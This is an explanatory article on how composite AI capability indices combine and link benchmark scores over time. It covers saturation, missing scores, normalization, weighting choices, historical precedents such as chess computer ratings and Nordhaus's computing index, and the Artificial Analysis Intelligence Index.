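# Composite AI capability indices and the linking of benchmarks over time

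## Why benchmark scores are combined, and what any combination must decide

A composite AI capability index combines an AI model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, investors and governments rely on them to judge how fast AI is improving.

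The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. A trend line from 2022 to 2026 therefore has to move from one benchmark to another. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, the limited supply of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of model releases constrained its analysis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had a similar problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

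Composite indices are one response. Some rely on linking (also called stitching), which places results from different tests on one scale using test-takers or questions that the tests share.

### What a score is, and how it stops being useful

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents some task or ability, and that a research community typically adopts as a shared way to compare models. The simplest metric is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each worth about half a percentage point. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%.

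GPQA Diamond is also a good current example of saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.25% on the leaderboard of the testing company Vals AI. By September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page had scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is one and a half questions. (Vals AI prompts each model in two ways, which presumably explains the half.) A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, so the order of the top three means very little. The model in first place was a preview from February, ranked above several later releases. Vals AI has archived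 the test and no longer runs it on new models.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's saturation by how close its top five scores are. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap and call the result R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well apart. They also require the leaders to be near the benchmark's ceiling. If the leaders bunch together at a low score, the test has stagnated, and a new kind of model may well spread them out again.

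Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends a good deal on how they compute the standard error. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which makes every test look noisier than it is. Under this rule, the Vals AI scores give GPQA Diamond an index of about 0.97. Using the full question count of 198 lowers the index to about 0.64, which is classed as moderate. In their own sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class when they switched between the two rules, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

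The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with larger test sets were less so. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence on this point is weak.

The real ceiling can also be below 100%, because some questions have a wrong answer in the key or no good answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the rate of invalid questions as high as 42% for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but this is probably not the rate for the whole test. The chart behind the figure plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of bad questions among the fifty that a screening method found most suspicious. GPT-4 also scored 92% on GSM8K, which would be very unlikely if 42% of all its questions were invalid.

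Benchmarks can also fail before they saturate. OpenAI had promoted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, as a measure of coding ability since 2024. In February 2026, the company dropped the test and recommended a different one, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had ended up in training data.

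The same loss of information happens at the bottom of the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Each benchmark measures well only over a band of ability, and models have crossed such a band in a year or two.

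### Why models released years apart share no test

Testers retire saturated benchmarks, so new models are never run on them, and developers drop them from their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, two tests that developers used to report for every serious model. The paper cautions that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may omit it for cost or marketing reasons. There is also little reason to pay to run a 2022 model on a 2026 benchmark when it would score about zero, and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

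The resulting score matrix, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, has many empty cells. Ho and colleagues worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells. That is 19%, or between seven and eight scores per model, even after they excluded every model with three or fewer scores.

### Curves, logits and Elo ratings

Comparing models across the holes takes some assumption about how a score rises as a model gets better. The usual one is an S-shaped logistic curve. Scores stay near 0% while the test is far too hard, climb fairly steadily through the middle, and flatten out near 100% once the test is too easy. As a formula:

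score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is how far the model's ability is above the test's difficulty. At x = 0 the score is 50%, and at x = 1 it is 73%. The unadjusted curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it only approximates scores on a multiple-choice test, where guessing earns more than 0% on average.

The logit is the inverse of the logistic curve. For a score p it is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so a score of 73% has a logit of about 1. Logits stretch the two ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 logits, while going from 94% to 99% adds more than 1.8, about nine times as much for the same five points. The last few points on a nearly saturated test therefore count for a lot, which is a problem because noise and faulty questions affect those points most.

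Some benchmarks score models by human preference because there are no right answers to count. On the Arena website, people see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess that infers each player's strength from who beats whom. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the standard Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. The formula is the logistic curve again, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points. An Elo rating has no maximum, and it describes a model only relative to the opponents in the pool.

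### Three models and two tests

A hypothetical example with two tests, one easy and one hard, illustrates most of the difficulty. An old model has a score only on the easy test, a new model has a score only on the hard test, and a model released between them has scores on both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 50% |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 50% |
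| New | not taken | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the available scores gives all three models 50%, even though the table shows that the middle model is plainly better than the old one on the test they share, and the new model is plainly better than the middle one on the other test. The average discards this information. A linking method recovers it by using the middle model's scores on both tests.

Real data can give worse results than the example. Epoch AI lists scores for GSM8K and for OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems. Falcon-180B, from September 2023, has 54% on GSM8K and no score on the harder test. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has 53% on the harder test and no score on GSM8K. GPT-4 has scores on both, with 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the harder test. Averaging each model's available scores gives Falcon 54%, DeepSeek-R1 53% and GPT-4 46.5%, which ranks Falcon first even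 though it is the weakest of the three.

### The decisions behind every index

Anyone who builds an index has to settle the following, whether or not they write the answers down.

1. Which benchmarks go in. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that it runs itself. It removed three tests, added two and swapped three more for revised versions. The lead of the top model over the best open-weights model (one whose files anyone can download, or soon will) was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new.

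2. Which scores to accept. The same model gets different results depending on who runs the test and how. Stanford HAI notes cases of models doing worse in independent testing than in their developers' own reports, and then assumes for its charts that company figures are accurate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results come from 484 of the 500 tasks, and the group substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks, in February 2026. Even "the model" is ambiguous: Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the new Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

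3. How to normalize, that is, convert scores in different units or ranges to a common range. One component of the Intelligence Index is an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* subtracts 500 from it and divides by 2,000, so that a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Somebody had to pick the 500 and the 2,000. Stanford HAI expresses the year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline instead, so 105% is 5% better than people.

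4. What weight each benchmark gets. The nine tests in the Intelligence Index carry between 5% and 15% each. Equal weights would be a choice as well, and so is handing the matter to a statistical model. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from overlapping results and treats performance on harder ones as more informative.

5. What to do about gaps. The compiler can average what is there, fill the holes with zeros, drop incomplete models, estimate the missing scores or pay to run the missing tests. In the three-model example, zeros give 25%, 50% and 25%, which makes the middle model the best of the lot, and dropping incomplete models leaves only the middle one. Running everything is the cleanest option but gets expensive: Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting costs Artificial Analysis $10.04 per task.

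6. What the unit is. A weighted average comes out in something like percentage points of a particular basket of tests. A latent scale, meaning one that nobody observes and that a statistician estimates as the best explanation of the scores, has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI pins the ECI down by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and calls the scale arbitrary.

These choices constrain one another. An index compiler who runs every test in-house will have few missing scores, but can afford to run only a handful of benchmarks and can include only models that are still available. Using published scores lets the index reach back years, but those scores come from different test conditions and leave more gaps.

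### Four views

Researchers and firms have made these decisions in four broad ways. Some choose the benchmarks and weights themselves and publish a weighted average, as Artificial Analysis does with its Intelligence Index. Others estimate a latent scale from the results of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, as Epoch AI does across 41 benchmarks in the ECI and Artificial Analysis does in its separate Progress Index. Others tie the number to something outside the tests, either by weighting tasks by their economic value or by measuring in human working time. METR does the latter with its time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Still others would publish separate scores for different abilities instead of a single number.

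## Earlier attempts to follow AI progress across changing tasks

The problem of comparing machines that never took the same test predates large language models. Swedish chess enthusiasts faced it in the 1980s, as did the economist William Nordhaus when he compared modern computers with mechanical calculators. Both produced a long data series. Later projects to track AI as a whole collected results on many more tasks, but little data that connected one generation of tests to the next.

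### Chess computers

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess computers since 1984. Its members played the games at home on their own machines, usually in matches of 20. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. The association calculated each computer's Elo rating from the average rating of its opponents and the points it scored against them.

Old and new chess programs can be compared directly because any program can play any other, but this works only when their ratings are fairly close. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to score 91%, or about 18 points in a 20-game match. With an 800-point gap, the weaker program can expect a fifth of a point from such a match. The SSDF considered matches across gaps of more than 400 points meaningless, for much the same reason that a saturated benchmark is uninformative.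 To compare programs further apart, the testers needed a chain of programs in between.

Programmers tuned their opening libraries to beat the main competitors on the market, which was part of the reason the testers also matched new programs against old ones that members still owned. When the association dropped obsolete computers from the printed list, it kept their games in the calculation. The first list of 1995 showed 59 computers, but its ratings used 41,088 games played by 136 computers.

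Games between chess computers determine only the differences between their ratings, so the SSDF used several hundred tournament games between computers and people to set the overall level. Such games became harder to arrange as the programs improved, which left the higher ratings less firmly tied to human play.

The ratings also had sizeable errors. One computer, the Mephisto Polgar, entered the list with a rating of 2057 after 94 games, but its rating was 1973 after 1,693 games. The testers also noticed that the gap between the top and bottom of the list shrank as games accumulated, which is more worrying for a long series. They suspected a flaw in the Elo system but weren't sure. Such shrinkage hardly affects the ranking of current programs, but it would make a decade of progress look smaller than it was. The list also rates each program together with its hardware, and doubling the clock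 speed added about 70 points.

The series was still running 35 years after it began. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019) reports ratings with 95% confidence intervals, and its latest platform is an eight-core AMD processor.

### Two centuries of computing

Progress is harder to measure in computing than in chess, because the rules of chess have stayed the same while the tasks computers perform have changed along with the machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles price and performance data for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, while a computer in 2000 might run a chess program or a simulation of quantum physics.

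His unit is a person calculating by hand. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. For the earliest machines, Nordhaus used addition time. For later ones he used formulas that combine several properties of a machine, such as this one by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

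The numerator is an estimate of how much information the machine handles in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For modern computers, Nordhaus used benchmark suites, mainly SPEC, which its publisher revised every two or three years. He put the different measures on one scale by comparing each machine's rating with that of a reference machine. In the resulting series, computing power grew about two-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and growth sped up sharply around 1944.

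A chain of this length could drift far without anyone noticing, so Nordhaus checked it using addition and multiplication, which modern computers can still perform. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula converted those times into a computing power of 470 billion. The chained index had given the same machine 410 billion, a discrepancy of 15%, which is tiny on a scale that long.

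AI benchmarks rarely allow this check, because a current AI model would get nearly full marks on most tests from 2018. Speed has no maximum, so addition can still distinguish between the machines of 2006. Even for computers, the check covers only arithmetic. Nordhaus thought that an index based on modern tasks would have shown even faster progress, since early machines couldn't feasibly do those tasks.

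Nordhaus's comparison of two PC benchmarks, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, is less reassuring. Across the 30 machines tested on both, the logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.962. Yet performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on SYSmark98 and 27% on WorldBench. The data cover only 11 months and both growth rates have large standard errors, so the true gap may be smaller. But Nordhaus also found the discrepancy in the results for individual programs such as Excel, and nobody he asked could explain it. Two benchmarks can evidently agree closely on which machines are better and still give different rates of progress.

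He also complained that none of these benchmarks weighted its tasks by economic importance, as a proper price index would.

### One chart per task

Researchers who tracked AI itself mostly charted each task separately. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how much algorithms had improved for a given amount of computing hardware. MIRI listed the domains as logical satisfiability (SAT) solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a kind of optimization problem) and some forms of machine learning.

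Grace found that in many of these areas, gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The comparison with hardware let her discuss chess and factoring together without a common scale, though it was rough because the data were often noisy. Machine learning appeared to progress more slowly than the other areas. AI Impacts, a research group that summarized her findings, reports steeply diminishing progress there in percentage accuracy. Some of that slowdown may come from the unit, since accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%. AI Impacts also noted that the findings did not reflect machine learning's faster progress since 2013.

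The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attempted wider coverage in 2017. It wanted to know which kinds of AI raised legal, political and safety questions that it needed to start addressing. It collected results from blog posts, specialist websites, review articles and research papers in a public notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), which outsiders could add to. Eckersley's *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* described a taxonomy of subproblems, including game playing, reading comprehension and computer vision, with separate metrics for each. The notebook was useful for looking up progress on a particular problem, but it had no way to combine results across problems. EFF stopped updating it after 2017 and now keeps it online for historical interest.

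The AI Index started in November of the same year. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, told Stanford News (2017) that people were "flying blind" in discussions of AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) covered the volume of activity in the field, such as conference attendance and investment, and technical performance on particular tasks. Despite its name, the AI Index did not combine these measures into a composite capability index. Of the three projects, only the AI Index became a lasting series, and it still appears every year. Its editors choose benchmarks for each type of task and often compare the results with human performance, so readers get many short trend lines.

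The largest survey of such trend lines, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), analyzed 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Its data came from Papers with Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and results. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to show much of a trend.

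Ott and colleagues grouped the longer histories, 1,079 curves of record scores, by shape. They assigned 460 to a cluster that resembled steady growth and 378 to one where scores came close to their final level early and then flattened. The other 241 looked more like a long standstill followed by a jump. A flat curve can mean that the benchmark is saturated, that the technology has stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

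To show such different benchmarks on one map, they divided each new record's gain by the total gain on that benchmark:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

Relative improvements can be used to find bursts of progress within a benchmark. They cannot be used to compare the amount of progress between benchmarks, because they add up to 1 on every benchmark by construction. A benchmark where the record rose from 50% to 55% gets the same total as one where it rose from 10% to 90%. Each new record also makes all the earlier relative improvements smaller. Ott and colleagues would have preferred to use a floor set by trivially simple algorithms and a ceiling set by human experts for each benchmark, but almost no benchmark had both.

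Their source, Papers with Code, was also incomplete. They sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found 14 with record results that belonged on the site, including some already there. From these, they estimated that the site had captured about a third of all record results. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half.

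### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

For a while, language researchers had a composite score in GLUE, a benchmark released in 2018 that averaged results on nine English language-understanding tasks. A system based on ELMo, an early language model, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special expertise.

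In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks. They again took a plain average, explaining that they lacked a fair way to weight the tasks. Their best baseline scored 71.5 on the new suite, and people scored 89.8. On a chart combining GLUE and SuperGLUE results, the best score would therefore drop by 17 points during a year of rapid progress.

The SuperGLUE paper contains some of what would have been needed to link SuperGLUE scores to GLUE scores. SuperGLUE kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, one with the same data and the other in a new format. BERT scored 80.2 on GLUE and 69.0 on SuperGLUE, which were 6.9 and 20.8 points below the human estimates. These gaps suggest that one GLUE point corresponded to about three SuperGLUE points in this range.

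But that conversion rests on two test-takers, and a straight line fits any two points. The human scores on the two suites also came largely from different groups of people. A dependable conversion would have required scores on both suites from many systems, including some well below BERT and some well above it. Wang and colleagues wanted a harder target for new methods, which did not require linking the two suites, and SuperGLUE scores began a separate series.

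The SSDF's chess testers kept old programs playing, and Nordhaus could run the oldest task on a new machine, which gave both an overlap between generations of tests that GLUE lacked. A long series needs this overlap, and somebody has to collect it while the old systems still run and the old tests can still tell them apart. Few of the AI projects did. Epoch AI's ECI depends on such overlap.

### What happened to Papers with Code

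Benchmark results can disappear even after someone has collected them. Ott and colleagues had advised benchmark creators to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers with Code. The site had joined Facebook AI in 2019 with assurances that it would remain neutral, open and free. Meta, formerly Facebook, shut it down in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, which aims to replace the site.

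*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that some of the information, including historical benchmark tables and task leaderboards, is not fully recoverable. People other than the papers' authors had contributed many of the entries. Some of the data survives because Ott and colleagues built their database from a July 2022 export and deposited it in a public archive. The next three years, when language models changed most, are less well covered.

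Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it would continue the work. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Hugging Face accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its own platform. That excludes most of the leading commercial models, so the replacement can't fully record the frontier. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a revival of Papers with Code at a similar web address. It held about 3,000 evaluations after one week, according to Niels (2026) in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

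Language models now make it much easier to rebuild such tables from papers. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used them to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers in one subfield, machine learning on networks of linked data points. In a test on one table, several models made no errors in the numbers they extracted. Deciding which results belong together is harder, because two papers may use the same dataset with different metrics or test procedures. Ritzert filters out most such cases but expects some incompatible results to remain on the same leaderboard.

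Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. In 67% of the papers that Ritzert analyzed, a significantly better result for at least one method had already been published elsewhere. That figure is probably somewhat inflated. A paper contributes about 31 results on average, and each is compared with the best earlier result, so some differences will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Still, a method may have been tuned carefully in one paper and hardly at all in another, which makes it a poor link between their results.

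## Weighted averages with weights chosen by the compiler

A compiler can avoid the inconsistencies of published scores by running every test in-house. The simplest index built this way is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's normalized score on one benchmark. Each w is that benchmark's nominal weight, the share of the index that the compiler assigns to it. The weights add up to 1.

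### The case for a plain average

Anyone with the component scores can recompute the total. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a total of 58 on version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The model scored 46% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, each weighted 15%, which adds 6.9 and 8.85 points. It scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and 61% on the physics test CritPt, each weighted 10%, which adds 6.8 and 6.1 points. These four results make up about half of the 58.

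Readers who dislike the weights can also substitute their own. GPT-6 Astra scores 57, one point behind Opus 5.5. It trails Opus 5.5 by four points on FrontierCode and leads it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. A reader who cares more about research than software could move ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science. That would shift the comparison by 0.8 points in favor of GPT-6 Astra, which is most of the published lead. When a statistical model sets the weights, the equivalent judgments are harder to find and change.

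If every language model has taken every test, a statistical model may not add much. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, compared plain averages with the Rasch model, which estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. On a dataset called Civil Comments, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the language models identically. The rankings matched because, under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability when every language model answers the same questions.

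In-house testing also removes differences in how people run a test. For example, Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark of questions about long professional documents, sends the raw file to each developer's own document reader. Artificial Analysis extracts the text beforehand and gives every model the same extract. It also uses a different AI model to grade the answers, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's, even though the tasks are the same.

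The conditions can't be perfectly equal, though. On HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. A model that cannot process images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. The firm has also listed some models, especially older ones, with estimated scores pending its own tests.

### Converting scores to a common range

Suppose a model scores 55% on each of two multiple-choice tests. The first, like GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, and the second, like the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, has ten. The raw average is 55%, but random guessing would earn 25% on the first test and 10% on the second.

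Hugging Face corrected for this in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it launched in 2024. It set the chance level to 0 and the maximum to 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

The model's two scores become 40 and 50, with an average of 45. Rescaling also changes the size of a lead. Ten raw points become 13.3 on the four-option test and 11.1 on the ten-option test, so the four-option test gains influence although the nominal weights haven't changed.

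Neither the raw nor the rescaled score takes account of how other models did. A z-score does:

z = (score − average score of all models) / standard deviation of their scores

If a model scores 55% on a test where models average 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its z-score is +1. If it also scores 55% on a second test, where the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 5 points, its z-score there is −1. The mean of the two z-scores is 0, so the model is average overall.

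Z-scores put tests with very different spreads on the same scale, but they depend on which models are in the comparison. If a compiler recalculated them every year using only that year's models, the average would always be zero, however much the models had improved, so a long series needs a fixed reference group of models.

Z-scores can also convert between units. On a personal site, Vyas combines the Intelligence Index, an index from Vals AI and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, and adds the ECI for models that have one. ECI values aren't percentages, so Vyas rescales them to the same mean and standard deviation as the combination of the other three.

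### Mean win rate and Elo

Ranks avoid the problem of units. HELM, a set of evaluations that Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests. If the model in the example beats 17 of 20 others on the first test and 3 of 20 on the second, its win rates are 85% and 15%, and its mean win rate is 50%.

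Ranks discard the size of each lead. They can also let a third model reverse the order of two others, as in this hypothetical example:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 5 | 53% | 55% | 54% |

With only A and B, A wins three of the five tests, so its mean win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Adding C leaves A at 60%, because A beats both opponents on the first three tests and neither on the last two. B now beats one of its two opponents on the first three tests and both on the last two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 50% + 2 × 100%) / 5 = 70%. B takes the lead even though A's and B's scores haven't changed, C has the lowest average score of the three, and A's average is eight points higher than B's.

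The reversal happens because C falls between A and B only on the tests that B wins. A leaderboard that adds models every week will run into cases like this, especially among closely ranked models. HELM's 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, uses the mean of rescaled scores instead.

Elo ratings also need a conversion before they can enter an average of percentages. The one Elo component of the Intelligence Index is AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Artificial Analysis converts its ratings with a formula that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

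component score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The firm anchors the scale by giving GPT-5.5, at its medium effort setting, a rating of 1,000, which converts to 25%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which led the test in October with 1,812, gets 65.6%. The test has a weight of 15%, so this adds 9.8 points to the model's index. When the firm adds a model, it freezes the rating that the index uses, so models added later can't change earlier totals.

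The straight-line formula keeps Sonnet 5.5 five points ahead of a model rated 100 points below it, and doesn't reach its maximum until a rating of 2,500. If the component used each model's expected win rate against the anchor instead, it would already be saturated. Under the standard Elo formula, Sonnet 5.5 would beat GPT-5.5 about 99% of the time, and the model 100 points below Sonnet 5.5 would still win about 98%.

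### Arithmetic and geometric means

Computer scientists argued about how to average benchmark results long before language models existed. Philip Fleming and John Wallace's *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) showed that averaging ratios can produce contradictory results. Suppose computer A runs one program in 10 seconds and another in 40, while computer B takes 20 seconds for each. B's times divided by A's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. But A's times divided by B's are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so A looks 25% slower.

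Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. It gives exactly 1 in both directions, so the choice of reference machine no longer matters. SPEC, which publishes the suites that Nordhaus used for modern computers, adopted it. James Smith objected in 1988 that a geometric mean of running times doesn't correspond to time that anybody spends. In the example, A needs 50 seconds to run both programs and B needs 40, so someone who has to run both finishes 10 seconds sooner on B.

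Most AI scores are percentages of a fixed maximum, so they need no reference machine. The choice of mean still affects how much each gain raises the index. In a geometric mean, doubling a score from 5% to 10% has the same effect as going from 45% to 90%, and a single zero makes the whole index zero. On a new and very hard test, one or two lucky answers could greatly raise a weak model's index.

Another drawback of the geometric mean of percentages is that it can rank models differently depending on whether it is computed from success rates or error rates. Suppose one model scores 98% and 40% on two tests, and another scores 90% and 44%. The second model has the higher geometric mean of success rates, 62.9% against 62.6%, but the first has a much lower geometric mean of error rates, 11% against 24%. The arithmetic mean puts the first model two points ahead either way, which seems a good reason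 to prefer it for percentages.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of the index, introduced in November 2026, has nine tests in four equal categories:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across several business apps | 5% |
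| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows at a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
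| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% |

Even with four equal shares, the weighting depends on where the firm draws the categories. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both test a model working at a command line, and together they make up 25% of the index, as much as a whole category. A benchmark's effective weight, which is how much it influences differences in the index in practice, can also differ from its nominal weight.

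The 15% weight for AA-Omniscience consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating, where hallucinating means giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. This split determines how much honesty counts relative to knowledge, and a hospital might want a different one. The second part is scored as 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model that declined to answer any of the 3,000 questions would apparently get the full five points.

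Scoring rules matter as much as weights. GDP.pdf gives credit for an attempt only if the answer meets every criterion, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If a model met each criterion independently 90% of the time, it would pass about 26% of attempts. At 95%, it would pass about 52%. In practice failures tend to cluster, so the effect is probably smaller, but a modest improvement in the work can still raise the score a lot.

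Removing easy questions has a similar effect. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2. The firm left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra led the subset with 72% in October. If it also solved the other 30, its score on the full test would be 84%. For any two models that solve all 30 easy problems, the cut multiplies the gap between their scores by 1.75. This makes it a kind of normalization, even though no formula for it appears in the index.

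The firm increasingly relies on secret questions to prevent developers from training on the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and in October it raised it to 60%. This makes the index harder to game, but also harder to check, because outsiders can't rerun most of the tests, although they can recompute the average from the component scores. FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15%, launched on the same day as the new index, so outsiders had no time to find its faults beforehand.

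Artificial Analysis publishes separate capability indexes for law, healthcare, finance and other fields, each with its own weights, rather than treating these weights as right for every purpose.

### Weights from a theory of human cognition

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to base the weights on something more lasting than a firm's view of current usage. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide what that includes. The theory is a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from patterns in people's results on many tests.

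They take ten domains from this theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each contributes up to 10 points to an AGI score out of 100. GPT-4 scores 27 and GPT-5 scores 57. Most of the gain came from reasoning (0 to 7 points), mathematics (4 to 10) and auditory processing (0 to 6).

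The score compares models with a human adult, so it doesn't need to be rebuilt whenever models improve. Developers also have less control over what the score covers, and it includes abilities that most benchmarks leave out. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which an index of exam questions would not have revealed.

But the theory supplies only the list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth, and nothing in the psychology implies that auditory processing should count exactly as much as reasoning. An arithmetic mean also lets strengths offset any weakness, so a model could score 90 with no ability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean would give that model zero, but it would also give GPT-5 zero, so it is hardly more informative.

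### What happens when the tests change

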